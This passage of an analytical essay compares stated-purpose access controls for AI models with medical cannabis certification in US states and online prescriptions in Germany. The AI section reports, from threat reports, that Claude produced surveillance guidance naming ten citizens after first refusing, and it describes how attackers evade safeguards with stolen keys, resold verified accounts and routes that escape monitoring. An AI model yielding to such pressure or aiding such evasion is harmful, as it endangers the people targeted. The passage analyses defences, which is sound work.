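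Other users barely hid what they were doing. One man in Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" from 29 accounts and remarked that nobody knew the news was fake. Iranian propagandists signed up with foreign phone numbers, because Anthropic doesn't serve Iran, then told Claude where they worked and what they did. A Chinese contractor instructed Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. In a related case, Claude first refused to help with a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting produced guidance naming ten private citizens to be put under "control". Anthropic doesn't mention any false purpose in that exchange.

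Many of the weapons developers did not state a purpose. They spread the work over many sessions, and a cell in Yemen designing missiles hid what its software would steer. Strictly speaking, a user who states no purpose has no pretext. This is an argument for access programmes, because an application form makes such people either tell a lie that someone can check or go without access. A Russian team building a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who looked at one of those eight would have found nothing wrong.

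Some attackers also had the kind of record that an access programme looks for. One Chinese espionage group targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the bounties are genuine proof that the affiliate helped its victims, much like the credits for finding flaws that count towards Anthropic's Red Team tier.

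### Scientists who hid where they worked

The five biology cases in the September report are harder to classify. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, countries and institutions.

| Subject of the research | What the users hid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Location, and later the direction of the work | The classifier blocked the grant application; the platform's operator returned within days of a ban |
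| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Location and identity | Safeguards kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Location and identity, behind a reseller's account | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms as a source of drugs | Location | The classifier let most of the work through |
| Redesign of toxins | Location, and the names of the toxins in progress reports | The classifier let most of the work through |

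In each case the lie Anthropic could establish was about location, because the company doesn't offer its models in the countries concerned. The stated scientific purposes may well have been true. The venom researcher was looking for painkillers, and the poxvirus project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. The chikungunya application named civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, and later documents described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. The chikungunya case comes closest to a pretext, but the work could still have been meant for a vaccine.

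Scientists can also be sincere about their purpose while the programme they work for conceals its own. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had applied for access, the stated purpose would have been sincere but would not have shown how the programme would use the results. A reviewer would also need to know who controls the institute and where its results go. OpenAI partly addresses this by comparing the stated purpose with the institution's mission, but Biopreparat's researchers could have passed that check if the institute's public mission was as misleading as what its staff had been told.

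Anthropic concludes that filters cannot separate good from bad intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first conclusion better than the second. An access programme with an identity check would have rejected these scientists because of where they live, before anyone considered their purpose. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A ban by country therefore stops many harmless projects for each worrying one. It also failed to keep the worrying projects out, because resellers helped their users get around it.

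### Stolen accounts

A thief who uses someone else's account doesn't need a pretext, because the account's owner has already supplied an identity and perhaps a purpose. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, using only stolen API keys. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Anthropic says the activist's software rotated the keys so that its traffic blended in with the rightful owners'. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

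Stolen access also gives an attacker free computing and something to sell, but the cover it provides matters most for an access programme. If the key belongs to an approved security firm, the thief can pass as that firm, with its verified name, skills and permission to ask for exploits. Checking the firm's application more closely won't help the AI company detect the thief, because the application is true. Monitoring is also less useful than usual, because a thief's attack on a website may resemble the firm's authorised attacks on its clients' sites.

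Such keys and logins are plentiful. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined a collection of stolen data posted on Telegram in August. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI services, as well as dozens of API keys. A session token is the small file that keeps a user logged in. Anyone who copies it is logged in too, without needing a password or a second proof of identity. The multi-factor authentication that Anthropic asks approved defenders to use therefore protects the login but not a session that is already open. A list of permitted internet addresses, which OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, gives more protection against this kind of theft.

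Victims often find out from the bill. Kirk mentions a software architect who was charged $25,000 and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. A thief who wanted one dangerous answer instead of cheap bulk access would add hardly anything to the bill. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reported that at the end of August Anthropic began locking people out of their accounts if malware had stolen their login sessions. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, Anthropic also asks some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. This helps against made-up identities, but the owner of a stolen account may already have passed the check.

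Some thieves specifically want restricted models. One Russian-speaking group stole the keys of a company that supplies AI services, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. It also says other groups have looked for ways to reach restricted models through suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes.

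### Approved accounts for sale

In one forum thread that ReliaQuest found, a user argued that the only dependable option for criminals was an account in OpenAI's Trusted Access programme or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The user wrote that Fable 5 was cleverer than the Opus 4.8 model that Anthropic's programme then offered, but was no help to anyone who couldn't get past its restrictions. Several others asked how to get such an account, and one claimed to have already paid $500 for one. A seller then advertised accounts at $140 and gradually raised the price to $600, citing "high demand".

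ReliaQuest warns that it can't fully verify these claims, and there is good reason to doubt them. Anthropic describes another group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' questions to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins. A criminal who pays $600 for a verified account also has little recourse if it is fake. Although the advertisements are fair evidence that criminals want approved accounts, they only weakly support the idea that anyone can supply them.

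If the accounts are real, though, a seller who expects to make a profit must be able to get one for less than the $600 price, including the cost of the accounts that the companies close. The price is very low compared with what an attacker hopes to earn. The Russian-speaking group that attacked the AI companies had earlier demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million over data from a single victim. The verified name on a resold account belongs to someone else, so the buyer loses only $600 when the company closes it, unless investigators find the buyer by other means.

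Both companies forbid resale. The best defence depends on how the seller would have got the accounts, which the advertisements don't show.

| Origin of the account | What the company's records show | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| The seller lied on the application | A verified person with a plausible purpose | Stricter vetting |
| An honest applicant sold the access | A true application, then unfamiliar use | Monitoring, and penalties for the named user |
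| A thief took a key or session | A genuine customer, perhaps at a new address | Address limits and short-lived keys |

Anthropic or OpenAI could settle much of this by buying one of the accounts for a few hundred dollars. The company would learn whether the account worked and whose name was on it, and could then question that person. Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys should make a stolen or resold key lose its value quickly, but a dishonest account holder could still give a buyer a new key each week.

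Most resold access doesn't come from approved accounts. Kirk found sellers offering discounts of 70 to 90 percent by using stolen logins or credits meant for new customers. One service, Poison Claude, collected $100 sign-up credits and had nearly 900 active users. Another said it used credits for start-ups, which run to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. Companies grant these credits for a stated purpose too, and the sellers obtain them by registering fake accounts in bulk. Some buyers just want a bargain and many live in China, according to ITPro, so a reseller's traffic mixes harmless users with dangerous ones. The account behind the poxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor who sees a dozen different kinds of work from one account can suspect resale, but can't tell from the account's stated purpose which customer is dangerous.

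Government security officials have begun to mention resellers as well. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, advises organisations on defending against "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models carry out attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The warning concerns resale in general and doesn't mention approved defenders' accounts. According to the agency, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gained no capability that a typical attacker lacked, so they had little need for an approved account. The frameworks began as tools for authorised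 testing, but anyone could download them, so their makers' defensive purpose did nothing to restrict who used them.

### The absence of detected misuse

There is also evidence that the safeguards work. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. It appears to be the case in which the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up because the safeguards degraded the results, and that its employees switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they thought those were less well protected. The bird flu researcher also ended up on weaker models.

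ReliaQuest saw the same shift on the forums. Many criminals now prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. These models are less capable than the best commercial ones but more predictable for criminal work. ReliaQuest concludes that safeguards needn't be perfect to be worthwhile, since an attacker with a worse model does worse work. That seems right, but stronger public safeguards also make approved accounts more valuable, which gives more people a reason to lie on an application or buy access from someone who has. The forum user who recommended approved accounts did so because the restrictions on Fable were hard to get around.

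The absence of reported Mythos misuse is weak evidence about such lies, because few people would have had a chance to use them to get access. The report's cases end in August, before the Cyber Verification Program offered Mythos. Fable had been public only since June. The cases were also a selection, so the absence of Fable and Mythos is weaker evidence than it would be in a full count, although Anthropic says separately that it found no malicious cyber activity on either model.

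Even a full count of zero would depend on how good the monitoring is. Suppose that n approved users are misusing their access and that the company has a chance d of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches nobody is

(1 − d)^n

If a company had five such users and a 50 percent chance of catching each, it would find none only about 3 percent of the time, so a clean record would be reassuring. If the chance were 10 percent, it would find none 59 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies can supply the real detection rate. It is surely lowest for the users who matter most here, who ask only for things that fit their stated purpose.

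The September report gives some reason to think that d is well below 100 percent for ordinary accounts. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic also admits that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. A company that publishes such failures is more believable when it reports finding nothing on its newest models. But Anthropic can't review prompts and answers it never stored, and the chikungunya platform reached Claude partly through a service with zero data retention. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring, which could narrow this gap.

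Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do with AI. If these attackers have switched, the safeguards have kept them from misusing Claude, but potential victims are safer only to the extent that the other models are less useful for attacks.

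## Medical cannabis certification in US states

AI companies don't say how many applicants they approve, but several US states have released such figures for medical cannabis. Patients in these states need a doctor to certify that they have a medical condition the law accepts. The condition is the stated purpose, and the doctor controls access. The figures show a small group of doctors approving a large share of patients, mostly for conditions such as pain and anxiety that doctors diagnose largely from the patient's own account. It is much harder to tell how many of those patients gave a false reason.

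### What the doctor certifies and who pays

When states began to legalise medical cannabis, doctors couldn't prescribe it because federal law classed it as a drug with no accepted medical use. States instead had doctors write a recommendation, also called a certification, confirming that the patient has a qualifying condition and may benefit from cannabis. A prescription tells a pharmacist which drug to supply and in what dose, but a patient with a certification can usually choose any product in a licensed shop. In Michigan, patients can do this for two years before renewing.

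California became the first state to legalize medical cannabis in 1996. Its law named illnesses such as cancer, AIDS, glaucoma and chronic pain, then added "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief". Doctors could recommend cannabis for almost anything, so patients had little need to invent a listed illness. Colorado, Michigan and Florida later adopted narrower lists, which gave people a reason to describe their complaints as listed conditions.

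The patient pays the doctor directly. Mahon's *A handful of Pa. doctors approved 1/3 of medical pot cards* reports that new patients in Pennsylvania typically pay $100 to $200, which medical insurance doesn't cover. A doctor known for refusing patients would soon lose customers to one who approves them. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medical Marijuana Regulatory System Part II* (2013) describes 12 websites on which doctors advertised their evaluations. One offered a refund of half the fee to patients who didn't qualify, so the clinic earned twice as much from an approval as from a refusal. Five included advice not to worry about medical records, although state law required doctors to assess each patient's medical history.

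The Small Business Association of Michigan published a reporter's account of paying a Michigan clinic $150 in cash, a price that would have been $100 with medical records. The clinic didn't require records, though they are the main evidence of illness that an applicant doesn't control.

### A few doctors and many of the patients

The Colorado auditors found that 12 of the state's 903 recommending doctors had approved half of its 108,000 cardholders as of October 2012. One doctor had more than 8,400 patients. Michigan's auditors found a similar pattern twice (Associated Press, 2016; Michigan Office of the Auditor General, 2023). Spotlight PA, Mahon's news organisation, had to fight a legal case to get Pennsylvania's figures.

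| State and period | Busiest doctors | What they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, October 2012 | 12 of 903 | 50% of 108,000 cardholders |
| Michigan, fiscal year 2014–15 | 23 | 70% of about 84,000 applicants |
| Michigan, April 2021 to September 2022 | 18 of 1,495 | 62% of 134,709 cardholders |
| Pennsylvania, 2022 | 17 | Nearly a third of all certifications |

A doctor can also certify many patients in more than one state, so a single state's figures may not show the doctor's full workload. Mahon describes one doctor who issued roughly 14,500 certifications in Pennsylvania in 2021 and appears to have been among Florida's top certifiers at about the same time.

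Auditors in Colorado and Michigan compared these workloads with those of ordinary doctors. Colorado's auditors used a survey in which the average American doctor had 2,300 patients, and found that 16 doctors had each recommended cannabis to more people than that in a single year. The comparison is crude because a family doctor may see a patient several times a year about several illnesses, while a certifying doctor may see one only once, about a single illness.

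The conditions that patients reported are also suspicious, though less so than they first appear. In January 2013, 94 percent of Colorado's cardholders cited severe pain, 3 percent cited cancer and 1 percent cited glaucoma. But even if every patient were honest, far more would cite pain than cancer, because pain is much more common. *Indications for Medical Cannabis and Their Alignment With US-Wide Disease Prevalences* (Jugl, Smolinski and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that about 24 percent of Americans have chronic pain and fewer than 1 percent have cancer.

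The change over time is harder to explain by the prevalence of pain. In January 2009 Colorado had 5,051 cardholders, 87 percent of whom cited severe pain. The shares for all other conditions added up to 57 percent, so at least 30 percent of cardholders cited pain alone. By 2013, when the registry was more than twenty times larger, the same calculation gives at least 59 percent. The increase is consistent with drift, but it could also mean that the sickest people signed up first. The auditors couldn't check whether the patients who cited only pain came from the busiest doctors, because the state constitution kept individual records confidential.

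High volume has innocent explanations too. Tim Beck, who helped write Michigan's law, argued in a report by WGVU News (2016) that patients struggle to find a doctor who will approve a card, so a few doctors handle many of them. If so, honest patients would end up with the same few doctors as dishonest ones. Rebecca Maury issued nearly 14,700 certifications in Pennsylvania in 2022, the most in the state. She told Mahon that most of her patients were renewing and already knew their diagnosis. She leaves product advice to the dispensary's pharmacist. At her standard renewal price of $75, that many certifications would bring in at least $1.1 million a year, but she denies doing the work to grab money and says her prices are among the lowest in the state.

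Karen O'Keefe of the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalisation, makes a stronger point about time. She cites a study in which older patients' visits to primary care doctors lasted a median of 15.7 minutes. Doctors spent about five minutes on the main topic and about one on each of the others. A ten-minute call about cannabis alone may therefore be longer than many conversations about more dangerous drugs.

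These replies are a better defence of the care than of the screening. A doctor may be able to advise someone with a known illness in a short call, but is unlikely to detect a stranger who falsely reports pain. To judge the screening, a regulator would need to know how many people each doctor refuses and how many of the approved patients have the illness they claim. The audits count only approvals. Bryan Negrini, another Pennsylvania doctor, told Mahon that the way to find out is to randomly audit the process and review patients' charts. Pennsylvania's health department replied that its medical marijuana bureau had no legal authority to conduct such audits.

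### How Florida doctors match anxiety with post-traumatic stress disorder

Florida makes much more information public. A panel of its medical boards must review all certifications and report yearly on the doctors, the conditions and the doses. The Florida Boards of Medicine and Osteopathic Medicine's *Physician Certification Pattern Review 2026 Annual Report* (2026) covers July 2024 to June 2025, when 1,749 doctors issued 1.5 million certifications to about 963,000 patients. Each certification lasts up to 210 days, so patients usually need more than one a year.

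| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with 1,000 or more certifications | 335 | 366 | 367 |
| Their share of all certifications | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| Average certifications per doctor | 755 | 829 | 863 |
| Certifications by the busiest doctor | 34,383 | 33,739 | 27,299 |

The rise from 84 to 88 percent partly reflects growth in the programme. The average doctor issued more certifications each year, so more doctors passed 1,000 without necessarily taking patients from others. The share issued by the five busiest doctors fell from 7.7 to 6.7 percent. Florida's certifications come mainly from a few hundred high-volume doctors. Half of the certifying doctors issued 76 or fewer in the whole year, while the busiest averaged more than 100 per weekday.

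In Florida, a doctor must examine a patient in person before certifying them for the first time, whereas some patients in Germany have needed only an online questionnaire. Since July 2023, Florida doctors have been able to renew certifications by telehealth. In June 2025 they issued 126,793 certifications while 15,018 new patients joined the registry, so the in-person rule applied to a small minority of approvals. The rule probably makes it harder for doctors to approve people they have never met, but it can do little about patients who come in and lie about their symptoms.

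The state's list names ten conditions, including cancer, multiple sclerosis and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but not anxiety. Another clause covers conditions "of the same kind or class as or comparable to" those ten. To use it, the doctor enters the patient's condition in the registry and names the listed condition it resembles. Doctors used this clause for 618,673 certifications in 2024–25, about 41 percent of the total. When they named only one listed condition, it was PTSD in 65 percent of cases and multiple sclerosis in 28 percent.

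Of the conditions that doctors matched with PTSD, 87 percent belonged to a group the report labels "anxiety", either alone or together with pain. The group also includes depression, panic attacks and insomnia. Doctors often need the clause for pain too, because Florida accepts chronic pain on its own only if it comes from a qualifying condition. When doctors used the clause without naming PTSD, most of the conditions they entered were forms of pain, which they presumably matched with multiple sclerosis.

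The comparison between anxiety and PTSD has some basis, since American psychiatrists classed PTSD as an anxiety disorder until 2013. Comparing insomnia to PTSD is much harder to defend. Patients with either complaint may be telling the truth, and the registry openly records insomnia as the reason. The list has become less useful for separating people who qualify from people who don't, even though no one gave a pretext.

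False purposes are more likely among patients whose doctors list PTSD itself. Doctors listed it on 64 percent of certifications in 2024–25, up from 62 percent two years earlier. The five doctors who used the diagnosis most listed it on 73 to 99 percent of their certifications. Those who gave a specialty listed family medicine or paediatrics, not psychiatry, though Florida doesn't require doctors to list one.

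Jugl and colleagues compared how common each condition was in Florida's 2025 registry and in the population. PTSD was listed for about 81 percent of certified patients but affects 4.7 percent of the population. Multiple sclerosis was 47 times as common among patients as in the population, while chronic pain was no more common. Some excess is natural, because people who are ill seek treatment. But PTSD was listed for about 626,000 of the study's 771,180 patients. If 4.7 percent of Florida's roughly 22 million residents have PTSD, about six in ten residents with PTSD would need to have a cannabis certification for those listings to be accurate, which seems very unlikely.

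The 81 percent may include patients with anxiety whom doctors certified under the "same kind or class" clause by likening their condition to PTSD, because the study has no separate row for that clause. If so, part of the excess comes from doctors openly stretching the category, not from false diagnoses. Jugl and colleagues warn that a patient's main reason for using cannabis may differ from the condition on the certification. They suggest comparing the registry with patients' medical histories, which would show how many had the diagnosis before they asked for cannabis.

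Publishing the figures hasn't led to much checking either. Ninety-eight percent of certifications include an order for smokable cannabis, and the typical amount is 2.5 ounces for 35 days, the most that Florida normally allows. A reviewer learns little about a patient from an order that is almost the same for everyone. One entry for edible products low in THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, lists a daily dose of 999,999 milligrams, or about a kilogram, which must be a typing error or a placeholder. The panel made no recommendations in its 2026 report.

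In other states, legislators have widened the lists of qualifying conditions. Colorado added PTSD in 2017 and, in 2019, any condition for which a doctor could prescribe an opioid, according to the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment. Across the states that report patients' conditions, the number of patients citing anxiety rose from 5,067 in 2020 to 274,556 in 2022. Boehnke, Sinclair and colleagues, in *Trends in U.S. Medical Cannabis Registrations, Authorizing Clinicians, and Reasons for Use* (2024), think this was partly because large programmes such as Pennsylvania's had begun to accept it. A patient who would once have had to exaggerate back pain to qualify could now report anxiety truthfully. A registry can therefore contain fewer false claims after a state loosens its rules, even if the same people are using cannabis for the same reasons.

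### When adults could buy cannabis without a card

Legalising cannabis for all adults offers a way to test whether many medical cards were pretexts. People who claimed an illness only to buy cannabis legally then have little reason to renew their cards, so enrolment should fall if there were many of them.

Boehnke and colleagues found that medical cannabis enrolment fell in 13 of the 15 jurisdictions with legal adult use after shops opened to adults. In Arizona it dropped from 295,295 patients in 2020 to 129,836 in 2022. In Illinois, New Jersey and New Mexico, which are among the 13, enrolment rose in 2021 and then fell, but was still higher in 2022 than in 2020. From 2020 to 2022, enrolment in places that allowed only medical use rose from 207 to 301 patients per 10,000 people.

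Patient numbers continued to fall in some states. By February 2025, according to the Marijuana Policy Project, Arizona had 88,598 patients, 70 percent fewer than before adult-use sales began, and Michigan had lost 71 percent of its patients. But in Massachusetts the number rose by 90 percent.

Boehnke and colleagues offer several reasons why patients might leave. Some may no longer need legal cover for recreational use, which would imply that their medical purpose was a pretext. Others may have a genuine medical purpose but want to avoid the fees and appointments, or may buy the same medicine from an ordinary shop. *Canadians' use of cannabis for therapeutic purposes since legalization of recreational cannabis* suggests that this second group could be large. In early 2022, after Canada had legalised recreational use, 54 percent of the 5,433 people surveyed who used cannabis therapeutically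 held a medical authorisation.

Some people who falsely claim a medical purpose also have reasons to stay in the medical program. Medical cannabis is usually exempt from the special taxes on recreational sales, and some states let patients buy larger amounts or stronger products. Michigan's auditors suggest that these advantages lead people to seek out doctors who will certify them without a proper doctor-patient relationship.

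A short calculation shows how little the size of the fall reveals. Let s be the share of cardholders with a false purpose before legalisation, f the share of them who leave, and h the share of honest patients who leave. The total share who leave is

sf + (1 − s)h

In Arizona, the number of cards fell by 56 percent. Suppose that 90 percent of the people with a false purpose left. If 20 percent of the honest patients also left, then about 51 percent of the original cards were pretexts. If half the honest patients left, only 15 percent were. Nobody has measured either group's departure rate, and Boehnke and colleagues had no data on why individual patients didn't renew.

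Colorado's experience is consistent with patients having mixed motives. Recreational sales began in January 2014, but the medical registry grew to a peak of 117,239 patients that October, according to MJBizDaily's *Colorado medical marijuana patient numbers hit new low* (2024), and still had more than 100,000 in November 2016. If most patients had wanted only legal permission, the registry should have shrunk sooner, unless lower taxes on medical cannabis kept them on it.

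The people who eventually left the registry were mostly men. In March 2013, 68 percent of Colorado's patients were male. The Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Medical Marijuana Registry Program Statistics* (2025) shows 54,276 patients in December 2025, of whom 40 percent were male. Between those dates, the number of men fell by about 70 percent and the number of women by about 6 percent. Men have long been more likely than women to use cannabis, so we would expect this pattern if recreational users left first. But women may also have joined because of the qualifying conditions added in 2017 and 2019, and sick men may have been more willing than sick women to do without a doctor.

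### What reforms changed in Michigan and Colorado

In 2012 Michigan's legislators required doctors to state in writing that they had fully assessed each patient, including in person. This requirement relied on the word of the same doctors whose judgment was in doubt. In 2014–15, one doctor still certified an average of 45 patients per weekday. The state began random audits of certifications in September 2016. The second state audit provides some evidence of what happened next, with the busiest doctor's share falling from 14 percent of applicants to 9 percent of cardholders, or 31 patients a day.

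For the busiest doctors as a group, the change may have been much smaller. Their share was 70 percent in the first Michigan audit and 62 percent in the second, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers the top 23 doctors and the second only the top 18. In the second audit, no doctor outside the top 18 certified more than about five patients a day. Adding five such doctors would raise the group's share to at most about 70 percent, its level before the random audits. Adult sales also began between the two audits, in December 2019, so even the busiest doctor's smaller share may have nothing to do with the random audits.

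The state agency receives monthly counts of the patients each doctor certifies, and it told the Michigan Office of the Auditor General that some of the counts concern it. It believes confidentiality rules prevent it from referring those doctors to the licensing authorities, but the auditors point out that the same rules let its staff notify the police of falsified information. Michigan law also shields doctors from prosecution or discipline for certifying a patient unless the licensing board finds that they violated the standard of care, whereas doctors who prescribe opioids without a medical purpose can go to prison.

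In January 2011, Colorado's health department referred five doctors to the state medical board because they were the busiest, having made more than 22 percent of all medical cannabis recommendations over seven months. One had their licence suspended, another agreed to stop recommending cannabis, and the other three remained in good standing. By October 2012, the department had made no more referrals, and the five doctors who were then busiest accounted for 29 percent of patients. Demand had apparently moved to other willing doctors.

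The department had also been sending doctors lists of their patients and asking them to reply if they hadn't recommended cannabis to someone on the list. It sent more than 2,200 letters in 2012 and got one reply, from a doctor who had in fact signed the form. The letters could at best expose a forged signature, and only if the doctor replied.

After the 2013 audit, the department agreed to watch for risky patterns and refer more doctors, but the busiest doctors remained about as dominant. The top three accounted for 19 percent of patients in 2012. In 2021, the top three wrote 19,048 recommendations, equal to about 22 percent of the registry's patients that year.

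In 2021 the Colorado General Assembly passed a stricter law, *Regulating Marijuana Concentrates*. Patients aged 18 to 20 now need two doctors from different practices to certify them. Doctors must also give details such as directions for use, which makes a recommendation more like a prescription. They may no longer charge extra for recommending more plants, and the state must publish how many recommendations each doctor makes.

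There was good reason to suspect pretexts among patients aged 18 to 20, because people under 21 can't buy cannabis without a card. *The Problems with Medical Marijuana Program and 18-20 Patients*, published by One Chance to Grow Up, a group that campaigns against teenage cannabis use, counted 744 cardholders aged 18 in February 2021, roughly 70 times as many as were aged 17. Minors needed a parent's consent and two doctors, and both requirements ended at 18. Rates of illness don't rise 70-fold between 17 and 18. Some 17-year-olds may have been ill and had parents who refused consent, but this is unlikely to explain most of the jump.

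Westword reported from state data that the number of patients aged 18 to 20 fell from nearly 3,500 to just over 1,000 in 2023. That is a drop of about 70 percent, while the whole registry shrank by only about 25 percent between 2021 and May 2024. These patients couldn't legally switch to ordinary shops, so the new law, which required a second gatekeeper, is a much more likely cause than competition from adult sales. No other reform had such a clear effect.

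The law also raised the price of a card for patients with honest claims. A card for this age group went from $200 to almost $1,000, according to a person in the industry quoted by MJ Brand Insights, and patients had to renew it every six months. The same article describes a clinic that closed because its doctors feared for their licences if they wrote the required details. Its owner said the clinic had specialised in longer evaluations. The Colorado Sun reported that a 19-year-old with epilepsy had sued to block the law. Jugl and colleagues rate the evidence for cannabis in epilepsy as substantial, though mainly for two rare forms. The registry doesn't show how many of the roughly 2,500 young people who left it had an equally good claim.

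## Online cannabis prescriptions in Germany

In Germany, some patients get medical cannabis by filling in an online questionnaire, without meeting or speaking to a doctor. Imports grew about sixfold between 2023 and 2025, and the government thinks that many of the new buyers are recreational users who claim to be ill. In 2025 it proposed making them see a doctor. But the first restriction to take effect, in July 2026, applied instead to patients whose insurers had been paying for cannabis flower.

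### From questionnaire to parcel

German doctors have been able to prescribe cannabis flower, the dried buds of the plant, since March 2017. It was legally a narcotic at first, so they had to use a special prescription form. On 1 April 2024 a new law took medical cannabis out of the narcotics act, and since then doctors have prescribed it on an ordinary form.

The same reform let adults use cannabis recreationally but didn't allow shops to sell it. *Streeck*, an article from the pharmacy news service Apotheke Adhoc, explains that people who don't grow their own or join a cannabis club must either buy on the black market or get a private prescription online. This gave recreational users a reason to claim an illness just as cannabis became easier for doctors to prescribe. In most US states with recreational sales, by contrast, enrolment in medical cannabis programmes fell after recreational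 shops opened.

*Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Medizinal-Cannabisgesetzes* (2025), the federal government's bill to tighten the rules, describes how patients get cannabis online. A patient fills in a questionnaire on a telemedicine platform, and a doctor issues a private prescription, which the patient pays for. A mail-order pharmacy that works with the platform posts the cannabis flower to the patient. Health minister Carsten Linnemann says many of the websites are based abroad, as quoted in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Linnemann dringt auf strengere Regeln für Medizin-Cannabis* (2026).

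A questionnaire of this kind is an attestation, since every answer comes from the applicant. A recreational user can report back pain or insomnia as easily as a patient can, and anyone refused by one platform can give better answers on another. Some platforms offer a video call, which lets the doctor ask follow-up questions, but the doctor still depends on what the applicant says.

Doctors already had reasons not to approve people on a questionnaire alone. In June 2025 a Munich court ruled that a written medical history was not enough for careful treatment with a drug as addictive as cannabis. Professional rules forbid doctors from assisting in the misuse of their prescriptions. Doctors in the statutory insurance system, which covers most Germans, may not use video appointments to prescribe addictive drugs to patients their practice hasn't recently seen in person. This rule doesn't cover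 private prescriptions, which is where the platforms grew. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, attributes the platforms' success partly to heavy advertising of how quickly and easily people can order.

### What the import figures show

ABDA's *Die Apotheke* (2026), a statistical yearbook from the national pharmacists' federation, gives the official import totals through 2025.

| Period | Medical cannabis imports, tonnes |
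|---|---|
| 2022 | 24.9 |
| 2023 | 32.5 |
| 2024 | 72.9 |
| 2025 | 201.1 |
| January to March 2026 | 67.6 |

Schäfer (2026) reported in August, in *BfArM korrigiert Cannabis-Importe*, that the federal drugs agency had corrected the 2026 figure upward from 50.5 tonnes, which turned an apparent decline into a record quarter. Green had warned in *Germany Imported Over 50 Tonnes Of Medical Cannabis In Q1 2026* that the first figure might be too low. Linnemann's ministry expects flower imports to reach 300 tonnes in 2026.

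The government compares imports with insurance claims to argue that many patients are not really patients. Imports of cannabis flower rose by 170 percent from the first half of 2024 to the second, while flower prescriptions paid for by statutory insurance rose by only 9 percent. That rise and the yearly total imply imports of about 20 tonnes in the first half of 2024. Imports were about 80 tonnes in the first half of 2025, according to *Medizinalcannabis nach der Teil Legalisierung* (2025), a factsheet from the cannabis company Sanity Group. The government concludes that most of the extra flower went to people with private prescriptions. Linnemann goes further and describes the growth as misuse that largely has nothing to do with medicine.

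Cannabis companies reply that imports overstate what Germans consume, because firms re-export some of the flower and destroy some unsold stock. There is some support for this, since the trade publication Business of Cannabis describes a market heading for oversupply. But if German consumption had grown by only 9 percent between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, companies would have had to re-export, destroy or store nearly three quarters of what they imported in early 2025. Few firms would keep increasing their orders under those conditions, but these firms did. Business of Cannabis (2025) reported that imports had passed the annual limit of 122 tonnes by September and that the regulator then raised the limit by 70 tonnes.

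Insured patients can't account for the import volume either. *Stellungnahme zum MedCanG-Änderungsgesetz* (Müller-Vahl, 2026), an expert statement to the Bundestag (the German parliament), puts the number of people who get cannabis medicines through statutory insurance at about 63,000. If each used a gram of flower a day (an invented figure that ignores those who take extracts), they would need 23 tonnes a year. At the same rate, the 2025 imports would supply 550,000 people. The government is almost certainly right that private buyers account for most of the growth.

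But a private buyer isn't necessarily lying. Statutory insurers pay for cannabis only if the patient is seriously ill, standard treatment is unavailable or unsuitable, and there is some prospect of a noticeable benefit. A person with ordinary insomnia would not meet these conditions and would have to pay privately, even if the complaint was real. Cannabis SelbsthilfeNetzwerk, a patients' group, told the Bundestag about a patient who had once held a special permit to use cannabis. The patient applied unsuccessfully for insurance cover, and a former psychiatrist and the family doctor both declined to write a private prescription for reasons related to running their practices. The patient then found a doctor by video and received the flower by post. Import figures can't be used to tell such a patient from a recreational user who invented a complaint.

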